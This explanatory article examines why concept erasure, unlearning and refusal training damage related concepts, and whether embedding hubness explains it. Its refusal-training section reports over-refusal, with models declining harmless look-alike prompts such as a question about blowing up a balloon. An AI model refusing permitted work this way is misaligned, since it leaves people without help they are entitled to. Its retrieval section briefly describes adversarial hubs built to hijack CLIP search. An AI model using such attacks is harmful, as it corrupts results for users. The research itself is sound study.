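# Why removing one concept from an AI model suppresses related concepts, and whether embedding hubness explains it

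## What concept removal and refusal training do to related concepts

Developers sometimes need a trained AI model to stop doing one thing, such as drawing a certain cartoon character or answering requests about weapons. Concept erasure stops an image generator from producing a chosen concept, called the target. Unlearning removes chosen data or knowledge from a trained model without full retraining, and refusal training teaches a model to decline a kind of request. All three can also harm concepts that the developers meant to keep, especially those related to the target. Researchers have proposed several causes for this damage. Another possible cause is hubness, in which a few of the points that represent words or images in a model are among the nearest neighbors of a great many others.

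### The SEE benchmark

Erasing one concept can greatly reduce a model's ability to generate related ones. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) used four different methods to erase "cup" from the image generator Stable Diffusion. An image classifier recognized a cup in 92% of the images generated for that word before the erasure and in 8–10% afterward. For "wine glass", which they had not tried to erase, the recognition rate fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Three other models, which checked the images by answering yes-or-no questions, gave almost the same figures.

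This test is part of the Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark. SEE takes 79 everyday objects in 11 families, such as vehicles and furniture, and combines each with an optional size, color and material. Each attribute has three values or can be absent, which gives 64 prompts per object (4 × 4 × 4), from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. Saha and colleagues generated four images per prompt and compared six erasure methods: Unified Concept Editing (UCE), RECE, Mass Concept Erasure (MACE), SPM, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and AdvUnlearn. The cup figures cover only the first four methods.

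Across all targets, accuracy on the concepts to be kept fell from 92% to 67% under UCE and to between 53% and 58% under the other five methods. Accuracy was lower for concepts closer to the target. The same edits also erased too little of the target. After "vehicle" was removed, prompts for cars, buses and other specific vehicles still produced a recognizable vehicle more than 90% of the time. An erased object's attributes could also appear on another object in the image. For example, after "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird.

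After erasing "blue couch", the models failed to draw a blue chair, and after erasing "green broccoli", they failed to draw a green handbag, so erasure seems to have removed the color along with the object. But Saha and colleagues also show that the models fail to draw a red clock after erasing "large bed", which shares neither object nor attribute with the clock, so a cause other than resemblance is worth considering. This evidence is a single example image with no accuracy figure, and the failure could be due to chance.

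*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) independently tested five methods with EraseBench, and SEE also covers four of them. The table gives the results for erasing "cat", as the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the concept in the prompt.

| Method | Cat (target) | Lynx | Tiger | Panther | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100 | 94 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
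| ESD | 14 | 75 | 94 | 42 | 100 |
| UCE | 47 | 69 | 90 | 68 | 100 |
| Receler | 5 | 12 | 27 | 15 | 100 |
| MACE | 7 | 69 | 86 | 45 | 100 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 74 | 99 | 77 | 100 |

In EraseBench, erasure damaged other cat concepts, but "house" and "hot air balloon" stayed at 100%. In SEE, by contrast, the average fell steeply across a set of concepts mostly unrelated to the target. Different scoring probably explains part of this gap. SEE counts a white bus as a failure when the prompt is "red bus", while EraseBench checks only for the object, and houses and balloons are easy objects. Damage to concepts close to the target is therefore well established, but damage to distant ones is less certain.

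UCE's results also differ between the benchmarks. In EraseBench, the average score for similar objects fell only from 85.0% to 82.7%, compared with a loss of 25 points over SEE's much wider set. UCE was also the weakest eraser in EraseBench, leaving the target recognizable in 42% of images. Some similar objects lost far more than the average. Erasing "goat" cut "sheep" from 99% to 37%, while "bighorn sheep" stayed at 96%.

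### Embeddings and cosine similarity

"Close to the target" has a numerical meaning here. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, by which a model represents a word, prompt, image or passage. Training arranges these vectors so that things used or pictured in similar ways tend to point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how far two of them agree:

cos(x, y) = (x·y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

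Here x·y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For (4, 3) and (3, 4), x·y is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of entries. Saha and colleagues computed it on text embeddings from CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a shared space. Stable Diffusion also processes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so this measure is at least related to what the generator works with.

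### Erasing a concept from an image generator

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt's embeddings affect the picture through cross-attention layers. Weight matrices in these layers convert each embedding into a "key", which determines where in the picture the word has an effect, and a "value", which determines what the word adds there. Most erasure methods act somewhere along this path.

Closed-form methods rewrite the matrices in one calculation. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, give the usual objective, with UCE as the typical case. For a weight matrix W, the method looks for the change Δ that minimizes

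‖(W + Δ)C₁ − WC\*‖² + ‖(W + Δ)C₀ − WC₀‖²

C₁ contains the embeddings of the targets, C\* those of the anchors (harmless substitutes, one for each target), and C₀ those of the concepts to retain. The first term makes each target produce its anchor's output, and the second keeps the outputs for the retained concepts from changing.

Solving this for a single target c₁ with anchor c\* shows that the output for a concept y on neither list changes by Δy = s(y)·W(c\* − c₁), where s(y) = c₁ᵀ(c₁c₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)⁻¹y. It moves in the same direction as the target's output, scaled by s(y). If the retained concepts cover all directions evenly, s(y) is proportional to the dot product c₁·y, so a neighbor missing from the retain list moves toward the anchor in proportion to its overlap with the target.

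Fine-tuning methods remove a concept through many small training steps. ESD trains the weights to shrink the difference between the model's outputs with and without the target in the prompt. AdvUnlearn also uses an optimizer to search for prompts that bring the target back, then trains the model not to produce the target from those prompts. MACE combines a closed-form edit with a small trainable module for each target. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) rates fine-tuning as effective but slow, with a risk of overfitting and unintended damage to other abilities.

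Methods of a third type leave the weights alone and intervene while the model generates an image. The clearest example is AdaVD, from *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024), which subtracts the target's direction from the value vectors. In its simplest form, with u a vector of length 1 that points along the target, the operation is

x' = x − (x·u)u

What remains of x is perpendicular to u. The cost to a neighbor follows directly. If x also has length 1, then x·u is the cosine of the angle θ between them, and

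‖x'‖² = 1 − 2cos²θ + cos²θ = 1 − cos²θ

So x loses a fraction of its squared length equal to the square of its cosine with u. A neighbor with cosine 0.9 loses 81%, one with 0.5 loses 25%, and one with 0.1 loses 1%.

These percentages describe vectors, and only experiments can show how much of a vector can be removed before the image fails. Two concepts with similar text embeddings also need not have equally similar value vectors. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) describes a gate that AdaVD adds to the basic formula, which multiplies the subtracted part by a factor that stays near zero until the cosine passes a threshold. Upman, Jain and Gowda attribute the remaining damage to features that the target's vector shares with other concepts. Snoopy's vector includes whatever makes a drawing look like a cartoon, and a celebrity's includes the general structure of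 faces, so subtracting the whole vector removes some of those features from every other cartoon or face.

Researchers mainly measure damage by classifier accuracy on the generated images. This measure misses distortion, since a classifier can still label a lynx with a misshapen leg as a lynx. In a study by Amara and colleagues, 11 people compared pairs of images of concepts that should have survived the edit. They preferred the original model's images to UCE's for overall quality and freedom from distortion. Upman and colleagues use another common score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images statistically. A higher FID for a retained concept means the edit changed its images more.

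### Unlearning in language models

Unlearning starts from a forget set, the data whose influence should go, and usually a retain set, on which behavior should stay the same. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) writes the standard objective as

minimize: (forget loss) + λ × (retain loss)

with λ setting the balance. The basic forget loss comes from gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure backward on the forget set, making that text less probable.

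Without the retain term, the training objective does not protect the model's other knowledge. *UNO* (2025) states that gradient ascent can delete retained knowledge when the gradient on the forget data has a large component along the gradient on the retain data, because a step that unlearns the forget data then also unlearns the retain data. Alternating ascent with ordinary training steps on the retain data does not reliably prevent this.

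Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten topics, and compared each language model's perplexity before and after unlearning. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens (words or word pieces) over which a model's prediction spreads. An after-to-before ratio of 1 means no change, and a higher ratio means worse prediction. With gradient ascent and no retain set, the ratio for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on other passages from the same topic and 2.4 on different topics. Two less aggressive methods gave ratios of only 1.05 to 1.65 on the forget set, but the ratio was still highest there and lowest on different topics.

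Perplexity can overstate what a user would notice. Su and colleagues also tested the gradient-ascent models with multiple-choice questions about the same passages. Accuracy dropped by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on passages about the same topic and 2.9 on passages about other topics. The order is the same as for perplexity, but accuracy fell only 0.7 points more on related knowledge than on unrelated knowledge.

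General exams can also hide damage. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, studied models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, including one treated with RMU, a method that alters the internal states a model forms while reading text from the forget set. This model scored 56.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When a question about hazardous material preceded each of the same exam questions, its score fell to 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of that fall may be due to the distraction of any preface, but a model that Ling and colleagues treated with their own method scored 43.0% under the same conditions, so much of it was avoidable. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but answered "This is a saaaa" when a preface mentioned biosecurity.

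### Refusal training

Refusal training does not necessarily remove knowledge from a model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its common form, in which developers mix ordinary instructions and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals, and train the model to reproduce the paired responses. The loss is the usual one for language models, −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎), which increases as the model assigns lower probability to each token yₜ of the desired response, given the prompt x and the response so far. This loss does not specify the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts.

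Refusal training can cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The measure is the refusal rate on harmless look-alike prompts. Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. In the two larger models, refusals rose past 90% on harmful prompts and past 20% on the look-alikes. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found more over-refusal with 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals. Their Llama-3.1-8B model complied with only 39–41% of harmless look-alikes and responded to a question about blowing up a balloon with an apology and a warning. They counted partial and overcautious answers as refusals, so their standard for compliance was somewhat stricter than the figure suggests.

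*C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes training models only on refusals to about 700 harmful prompts, after which they refused nearly every harmless prompt as well. Refusals made up about 5%, 20% and 100% of the training data in these three experiments, and over-refusal rose in the same order. The models, prompts and judges all differed, so this evidence is only suggestive, but the ordinary examples seem to serve the same purpose as the retain set in unlearning.

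### Four candidate explanations

Under the hubness explanation, some concepts lie near very many targets, so they are damaged whichever target developers remove. Under the similarity explanation, the damage depends on how close a concept is to the particular data removed, a pattern that *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports for language models. A third explanation is that the target and its neighbors activate overlapping regions inside the network. A fourth is that models learn to react to incidental wording in their training examples. For example, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) identifies harmless phrases in harmful prompts as cues for refusal. Hubness has the least direct support, because it is inferred from research on nearest-neighbor search and no published study appears to have tested it on concept removal or refusal.

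## How hubs, shared directions and similar distances arise in embeddings

*Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) gives the standard account of hubness. The k-occurrence of a point x, written N_k(x), is the number of other points in the data set that have x among their k nearest neighbors. A hub is a point with a very high k-occurrence, and an antihub is a point with a k-occurrence of zero.

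Every list has k entries, so the average k-occurrence is always k, but data sets differ in how evenly the entries are spread across points. Radovanović and colleagues measure this with the skewness of the k-occurrences, which is the average of ((N_k − μ)/σ)³, where μ and σ are their mean and standard deviation. Skewness is 0 when the counts lie symmetrically around their average and positive when a few counts are far above it. Hubness is a strong positive skew. Because the average is fixed, when hubs appear in very many lists, many other points appear in few or none.

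One point can be the nearest neighbor of another without the reverse being true. If five points lie evenly on a circle and a sixth lies at its center, the center is the nearest neighbor of all five, but its own list with k = 1 includes only one of them. Five is the maximum in two dimensions. The limit is 2 on a line, and it grows exponentially with dimension. High-dimensional space can therefore contain very large hubs, but only some arrangements of the data produce them.

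To see when hubs appear, Radovanović and colleagues generated sets of 10,000 random points and counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbours of other points (its 5-occurrence). With normally distributed coordinates, the skewness of these counts was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. With coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1, it was 0.12, 1.54 and 5.45 in the same dimensions. In 3 dimensions, a point's 5-occurrence had almost no relation to its distance from the mean of the data, but in 100 dimensions the rank correlation was about −0.87 for both kinds of data, so the points closest to the mean tended to be the hubs.

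### Why points near the center become hubs

The normal, or Gaussian, case is simple enough to work through. Suppose each point has d coordinates, all independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance between two points is

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y

The squared length ‖x‖² averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). The dot product x·y averages 0, because positive and negative products cancel. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) point out in *GICDM* that two such vectors are almost perpendicular when d is large, so the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared lengths, as in Pythagoras's theorem. A point with a smaller ‖x‖² than most is therefore closer than most to every other point.

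Many text embeddings have 768 dimensions. For Gaussian data with that many dimensions, squared lengths average 768 with a standard deviation of about 39. Squared distances between points average 1,536 with a standard deviation of about 78, or 5% of the average. If a point's squared length is two standard deviations below average, its squared distance to the other points is lower by 2 × 39 = 78 on average, which is one standard deviation of all squared distances.

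Shigeto, Shimbo and Matsumoto (2018), in *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification Without Using* *Negative Pairs*, give the general formula. If each coordinate has variance s², and the squared lengths of two points differ by γ standard deviations, the average difference in their squared distances to other points is

Δ = γs²√(2d)

This also gives 78 when γ = 2, s = 1 and d = 768. The advantage grows with the square root of the dimension.

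The dot product still matters because the standard deviation of 2x·y is about 55, which is small compared with 1,536 but not with 78. A central point is therefore closer to other points on average, but it is not among the nearest neighbors of all of them. By a rough calculation, in a set of 10,000 such points with k = 10, a point two standard deviations below the average squared length should appear in about 90 neighbor lists, and a point of average squared length in only one or two. Points still appear in 10 lists on average, but central points take up most of the places in those lists.

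Removing the hubs would not help, as Salvy and colleagues note, because the next most central points would take their place.

### Similar distances

The 5% figure is an example of distance concentration, in which distances differ less, relative to their size, as dimension grows. For Gaussian points in 3 dimensions, squared distances average 6 with a standard deviation of 4.9, or 82% of the average. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, pointed out that a nearest neighbor is of little use if it is barely nearer than everything else. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, add that a little noise can then change which point is nearest.

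Concentration and hubness often occur together, because a small advantage in distance has more effect on which points are nearest neighbors when all distances are similar. But Radovanović and colleagues call them "related, but distinct". Concentration describes the overall spread of distances, while hubness requires some points to be systematically closer to the rest of the data than others are. Their main theorem shows that, in Gaussian data, the difference between a more central and a less central point in their distances to other points grows with dimension.

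Hubs and similar distances can each occur without the other. Points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in 768 dimensions form no hubs, even though their squared distances vary by only about 3.6%, less than in the Gaussian case. Nielsen and colleagues found strong hubness in the vocabulary vectors of three language models, where distances ranged down to zero.

### The dispute over the cause

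Radovanović and colleagues attribute hubs to centrality, which high intrinsic dimension amplifies. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Across 50 real data sets, the skewness of 10-occurrences had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with an estimate of intrinsic dimension. They then shuffled the values within each coordinate, which removes the dependence between coordinates and so raises the intrinsic dimension. In one data set with 216 coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of only about 8, shuffling raised the skewness from 0.83 to 5.49.

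Low and colleagues (2013), in *The Hubness Phenomenon: Fact or Artifact?*, argue that the underlying cause of hubness is a density gradient, a change in the density of points from place to place. Salvy and colleagues adopt this view and explain that where density changes, a point has most of its nearest neighbors on the denser side, so points in the densest regions appear in many neighbor lists. The edge of a data set has the same effect, because a point near the edge can only have neighbors further in. In high dimensions, nearly every point is near an edge. For example, in a 768-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, fewer than one random point in five million is at least 0.01 away from every face.

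High dimension alone is not enough to cause hubness. Salvy and colleagues generated 20,000 points in 32 dimensions and compared Gaussian data with points spread uniformly on a sphere. Hubs appeared near the center of the Gaussian data, but there were none on the sphere.

This result does not settle the dispute, because both accounts predict no hubs on a uniform sphere, where no point is more central than any other and the density is the same everywhere. Radovanović and colleagues had already reported that Gaussian data show no hubness under cosine similarity, which ignores length. They also explained this by noting that no vector is more central than the rest.

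The accounts differ for a sphere with two equally dense patches on opposite sides. The mean of the data is at the center of the sphere, and every point is equally far from it, so centrality with respect to the overall mean predicts no hubs. The density account predicts hubs inside each patch. Real data resemble this case more than a single Gaussian cloud. In most of their 50 data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found that k-occurrence depended more on distance to the nearest cluster center than on distance to the overall mean. If centrality is measured from the nearest cluster center, the two accounts mostly predict hubs in the same places. A hub in an embedding may therefore be close to everything of one kind, such as animals, and to little else.

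### Embeddings of unit length

Many systems scale their embeddings to length 1 before comparing them, which places every embedding on a sphere. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2cos(x, y), so the nearest point is the one with the highest cosine similarity. Because all the embeddings have the same length, none can become a hub by being shorter than the others, which was the only way hubs arose in the Gaussian case.

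However, scaling does not spread the points evenly over the sphere, and the uneven spread creates new density gradients. Salvy and colleagues measured the remaining hubness by the share of antihubs and by how many times more often the top 1% of points appear in neighbor lists than the average point. Without hubness, the share is below 1% and the ratio is slightly above 2. On average across several data sets and encoders, scaling to unit length lowered the share of antihubs from 20% to 12% and the ratio from 8.8 to 6.0. Differences in length thus explain some of the hubness in these embeddings, but most of it comes from direction.

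### Shared directions

Anisotropy is the tendency of embeddings to share a common direction, so that even unrelated ones have positive cosine similarity. One measure of it is the average cosine similarity over all pairs. For vectors of length 1, this average equals the squared length of their mean vector, so it is 0 if the vectors cancel out and 0.25 if their mean has length 0.5.

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2018) described this pattern in older word vectors, which give each word one fixed embedding. The vectors shared a mean vector up to half as long as a typical vector, and most of the remaining variation lay in a few directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found a far stronger effect in the language model GPT-2, where two random words had a cosine similarity close to 1 in the last layer. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel,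 2021) traced much of this effect to a few coordinates, often only one to three.

One large shared coordinate can give two vectors a high cosine. The vectors (10, 1, 2) and (10, −2, 1) have a cosine of 0.95, but without the first coordinate they are (1, 2) and (−2, 1), which are perpendicular. A high cosine between two embeddings may therefore reflect a component that all embeddings share, so it is informative only when compared with the cosine of unrelated pairs.

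*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) describes a related property of CLIP, the modality gap, in which image and text embeddings form two separate clusters. Each cluster has its own shared direction. An image can therefore be closer to an unrelated image than to its own caption.

### How anisotropy and hubness differ

Anisotropy concerns the average similarity of all pairs of points, not the differences between points that produce hubs. Gaussian data centered on zero have an average cosine of 0 but are strongly hubbed under Euclidean distance. Adding the same long vector to every point pushes all the cosines toward 1 but leaves the distances unchanged, so the hubs stay the same.

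Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2016) use the same fact in *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness*. Subtracting the mean from every point removes the advantage of central points if similarity is measured by dot product, but has no effect if it is measured by ordinary distance.

With cosine similarity, a shared direction can still produce hubs. Write each embedding of length 1 as

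x = a·u + √(1 − a²)·z

where u is the shared direction, a is the strength of the embedding's component along it, and z is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to u, which carries what is particular to x. For two embeddings with strengths a₁ and a₂,

cos(x₁, x₂) = a₁a₂ + √(1 − a₁²)·√(1 − a₂²)·(z₁·z₂)

Suppose every embedding has a = 0.7 and the z vectors point evenly in all directions. The average cosine is then 0.49, which is strong anisotropy. But the first term is 0.49 for every pair, so it cannot affect which neighbors are nearest, and there are no hubs.

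If one embedding instead has a = 0.75, its first term with each of the others is 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, a gain of 0.035. The second term, which distinguishes one pair from another, has a standard deviation of only about 0.018 in 768 dimensions. The slightly stronger shared component therefore raises this embedding's similarity to all the others by about two standard deviations, which is enough to make it a hub. The gain is proportional to the strength of the shared direction in the other embeddings, and would average zero if there were no shared direction. Anisotropy therefore leads to hubness when some embeddings contain more of the shared component than others.

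### Hubs in image encoders and retrieval

Hubness is common in embeddings from image models. Salvy and colleagues tested four image encoders on four collections of photographs, using 5-occurrences. Antihubs made up between 10% and 31% of the images. The top 1% of images appeared in neighbor lists between 4.4 and 16.6 times as often as the average image. The values were lowest for DINOv2 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and highest for the older encoder VGG16 on pictures of bedrooms. CLAP, an audio encoder, had a slightly smaller share of antihubs than any of these, at 9%.

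In text-to-image retrieval, each caption has a list of its nearest images. Hubness means that a few images are the best match for many captions. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) notes that other images rarely appear in the results. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) studied hubness with encoders that include CLIP. One test used 5,000 images with five captions each, so with perfect retrieval every image would be the top result for five captions. The largest natural hub was the top result for 102 captions, which is about 20 times that number but only 0.4% of all 25,000 captions.

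An attacker can create a much larger hub by altering an image slightly. Zhang and colleagues did this, and their image became the top result for more than 21,000 of the same captions. The embedding space therefore has points closer to most captions than the correct images are. Ordinary images do not seem to reach these points, so this result is a poor guide to the size of natural hubs.

Text can have the same effect. In *260624_NLP-colloquium* (2026), Deguchi reports a search for a single string that CLIP would rate as similar to any image. The resulting strings were mostly meaningless. The experiment compared one string for each of ten CLIP-type models with human-written captions for each image. On images like those used to find the string, the string had the higher average score in all ten models, and it scored higher than the human caption for 52% to 90% of individual images. On a different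 collection of images, its average was higher in only five of the ten models. Adding one such string to a database of captions cut the share of searches with a correct first result from 50.5% to 44.2%.

These scores also give a recent estimate of anisotropy. The score is 2.5 times the cosine, so in OpenAI's smallest model of the ten, human captions had an average cosine of 0.30 with their own images, while the string averaged 0.34 across all the images. A unit vector's average cosine with a set of images cannot exceed the length of their mean vector. The mean image vector is therefore at least 0.34 long, so the average cosine between two random images is at least 0.11 and could be much higher. Deguchi found that the string's embedding lies near the cluster of images and away from other texts, and suggests a connection with the modality gap. This fits the calculation above, where a stronger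 component along a shared direction brings a point closer to everything that has that component.

### Hubs in language models

A hub is not always an error. Nielsen and colleagues studied five language models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections. When a model predicts the next token, it compares a vector for the passage with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities. The researchers treated the ten most probable tokens as the passage's nearest neighbors and counted how often each token appeared among these neighbors across passages.

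The skewness was above 40 for every model and collection, and each model had at least one token among the top ten for more than 10,000 passages. These hubs were tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break, which are often reasonable guesses. The hubs depended on the kind of text. For the model Pythia on a mixed collection of web and technical text, the hubs' k-occurrence had a rank correlation of 0.71 with token frequency in that collection, but only 0.25 with token frequency in a collection of books. Pythia was right 39% of the time when its first guess was a hub and 28% of the time when it was not. Pythia already had hubs early in training, but they came to match word frequency later, which suggests the model learned to use them.

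By contrast, when Nielsen and colleagues compared the vocabulary vectors with each other, the largest hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces, placeholder tokens and fragments of code, and had no clear relation to frequency. The table gives the skewness of 10-occurrences for these comparisons, before and after scaling the vectors to unit length.

| Model | Original vectors | Unit length |
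|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 28.1 | 15.6 |
| OLMo | 48.5 | 2.9 |
| OPT | 133.8 | 187.7 |
| Mistral | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Llama | 120.0 | 51.8 |

Scaling the vectors almost eliminated hubness in OLMo, where only two hubs remained, but increased it in OPT. Differences in vector length therefore seem to be the main cause in OLMo but not in OPT, so results for one embedding space may not apply to another. Comparing whole passages also produced hubs, which appeared as neighbors of passages with unrelated meanings. The skewness in these comparisons was usually much lower, for example 12.4 for Pythia on the mixed collection.

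Whether hubs are a problem therefore depends on how the vectors are compared as much as on the vectors themselves. A language model does not compare vocabulary vectors with each other when it writes, so junk hubs among them need not affect its output, although they can mislead a researcher who uses the distances between these vectors to find related words. Attention layers do compare vectors while the model runs. Nielsen and colleagues expect no harmful hubs there, because attention compares only tokens already in the text, but they did not measure this.

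## The explanation from hubness and what it predicts

The hubness explanation holds that embeddings contain hubs, which are concepts that overlap more than others do with almost any target. It also holds that removing a target changes other concepts by an amount that depends on how much they overlap with it. Removing any concept should therefore damage the hubs.

Researchers have measured hubs, but mostly in image encoders and language models rather than among concept names. The second claim follows from algebra for the simplest erasure methods, and the third is close to the definition of a hub. The fourth seems untested. No study on arXiv appears to compare k-occurrence with damage from concept erasure, unlearning or refusal training, though one may exist elsewhere. The explanation's predictions are therefore derived from these claims rather than from experiments.

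The hubness explanation is attractive mainly because it could account for damage to concepts unrelated to the target. Salvy and colleagues point out that hubs appear among the nearest neighbors of points they are semantically unrelated to. If "red clock" were such a hub, erasing "large bed" might make a model fail to draw it.

### A worked example

Suppose every ordinary concept has an embedding of length 1 made of two equal parts:

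xᵢ = √0.5·m + √0.5·pᵢ

The vector m is common to all concepts, and pᵢ is specific to concept i. Because m and the pᵢ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, each part contributes half of a concept's squared length. Any two ordinary concepts have a cosine of 0.5, which comes entirely from m. An added concept h that lies exactly along m has a cosine of √0.5, or about 0.707, with every ordinary concept, so h is the nearest neighbor of all of them.

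Under projection, each embedding loses a share of its squared length equal to its squared cosine with the target, which gives the following losses.

| What developers remove | Loss to another ordinary concept | Loss to the hub |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary concept | 25% | 50% |
| Ten ordinary concepts together | 45% | 91% |
| The hub | 50% | – |
| One ordinary concept, after subtracting the mean | about 0% | about 0% |

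The figures for ten concepts come from projecting onto all ten directions at once. With n targets, the hub loses n/(n + 1) of its squared length, and every other ordinary concept loses half that fraction. Each target contains some of m plus a part unique to that target, and together the targets determine m almost exactly.

Subtracting the mean works because the mean of many ordinary concepts is very nearly √0.5·m. The subtraction leaves the target's private part, which is perpendicular to everything else. Deleting only p₁ from the original embeddings therefore protects other concepts, but the target keeps half of its squared length, and the remainder points the same way as the hub. A prompt for the target would then produce something generic, which may or may not count as a successful erasure.

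The 50% figure for the shared part is arbitrary. If the shared part makes up a fraction s of the squared length, an ordinary concept loses s² and the hub loses s. With s = 0.1, the losses are 1% and 10%. A smaller shared part therefore does less damage, but a larger share of it falls on the hub.

The anisotropy found in several models suggests that s is often well above zero, though some researchers expect it to be close to zero. *HOSE* (2026), which introduces a projection-based erasure method, argues that unrelated concepts should overlap little in high-dimensional text embeddings, so that developers could remove several at once along nearly independent directions. It allows that related concepts may share directions. Its experiments are a weak test of whether unrelated concepts overlap little, because they mostly remove one concept at a time. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly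 perpendicular, but trained embeddings are not random. Developers could measure s in minutes for the concept names in a given image generator.

### Large differences in rank from small differences in similarity

The hub in the worked example is extreme because it has no private part. A more realistic case has 10,000 concepts in 768 dimensions. Nearly all have a component of 0.7 along the shared direction and a private part that points in a random direction. One concept has a shared component of 0.75, and another has 0.65. For each, the table compares the number of ten-nearest-neighbor lists it should appear in with how much it should lose on average when developers project out another concept.

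| Shared component | Neighbor lists containing the concept | Average loss of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | about 1,000 | 27.6% |
| 0.70 | about 10 | 24.0% |
| 0.65 | almost none | 20.7% |

The concept in the top row is a hub with a k-occurrence about 100 times the average, but it loses only 3.6 percentage points more than an ordinary concept. The concept in the bottom row is an antihub and loses almost as much as the others. When distances concentrate, a concept that is only slightly closer to other concepts can appear in many neighbor lists, but damage that varies smoothly with similarity stays nearly equal across concepts.

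Hubness matters in practice only if something turns the small difference in similarity into a large difference in outcome, which a failure threshold could do. If an image became unrecognizable once its concept had lost 26% of its squared length, the hub would fail under about 81% of removals, an ordinary concept under 14% and the antihub under 0.3%. With a threshold of 30%, the hub would fail under about 9% of removals and an ordinary concept under 0.1%. Such a threshold is plausible because classifier accuracy depends on whether each image passes or fails. AdaVD's gate is another possible threshold.

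### Five predictions

The predictions of hubness depend on how an edit's damage to a concept varies with that concept's similarity to the target. Three simple rules cover the main possibilities. Under the squared-cosine rule, damage grows smoothly with similarity, as in plain projection. Under the cutoff rule, a removal harms every concept whose cosine with the target is above a fixed value. Under the neighbor rule, a removal harms the target's k nearest neighbors, regardless of how similar they are to it, so a concept's k-occurrence is exactly the number of removals that harm it.

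| Prediction | Squared cosine | Fixed cutoff | Target's k nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs suffer under many different removals | Slightly more than others | Yes | Yes |
| Antihubs escape damage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Over many removals, a few concepts take most of the damage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing a hub harms more than removing other concepts | Slightly | Yes | No |
| When similarities are nearly equal, one removal can harm a great many concepts | All suffer alike | Yes | No, always k |

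The first prediction follows from raw similarity alone, because a concept with a higher average cosine similarity to other concepts loses more on average. But raw similarity makes hubs only modestly more vulnerable, while with a cutoff or a neighbor list they can be suppressed a hundred times as often as other concepts.

Antihubs, the concepts with a k-occurrence of zero, are the better test of whether smooth similarity is enough to explain the damage. Radovanović and colleagues describe them as outliers, far from all other points. But in an embedding space with a strong shared direction, even an outlier has a fairly high cosine with every target. If erasure left antihubs unharmed in such a space, damage could not simply follow squared cosine.

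Suppression can have a heavy tail in two ways, and only the second is evidence for hubness. A single removal may suppress a few close relatives of the target far more than other concepts, which raw similarity predicts for any target with close relatives. Hubness predicts a heavy tail in each concept's total suppression over many removals, because the same few concepts should repeatedly be among the most suppressed.

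The fourth prediction separates the neighbor rule from the others. If each removal harms exactly the target's k nearest neighbors, removing a hub does no more harm than removing any other concept. Removing a hub would do more harm if the rule were reversed, so that a concept is harmed when the target is among that concept's k nearest neighbors. But then exactly k removals would harm each concept, and no concept would be harmed more often than another. A single neighbor rule can therefore predict that hubs are harmed more often or that removing them does more harm, but not both. Similarity predicts both because the overlap between two concepts is the same in either direction.

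The last prediction is that making an edit slightly broader could harm far more concepts. In the worked example, a cutoff at a cosine of 0.51 catches only the hub, and one at 0.49 catches every concept. The change is less abrupt with 10,000 concepts, but lowering the cutoff from 0.55 to 0.50 still raises the number caught per removal from about six to about 2,900, almost a third of the total.
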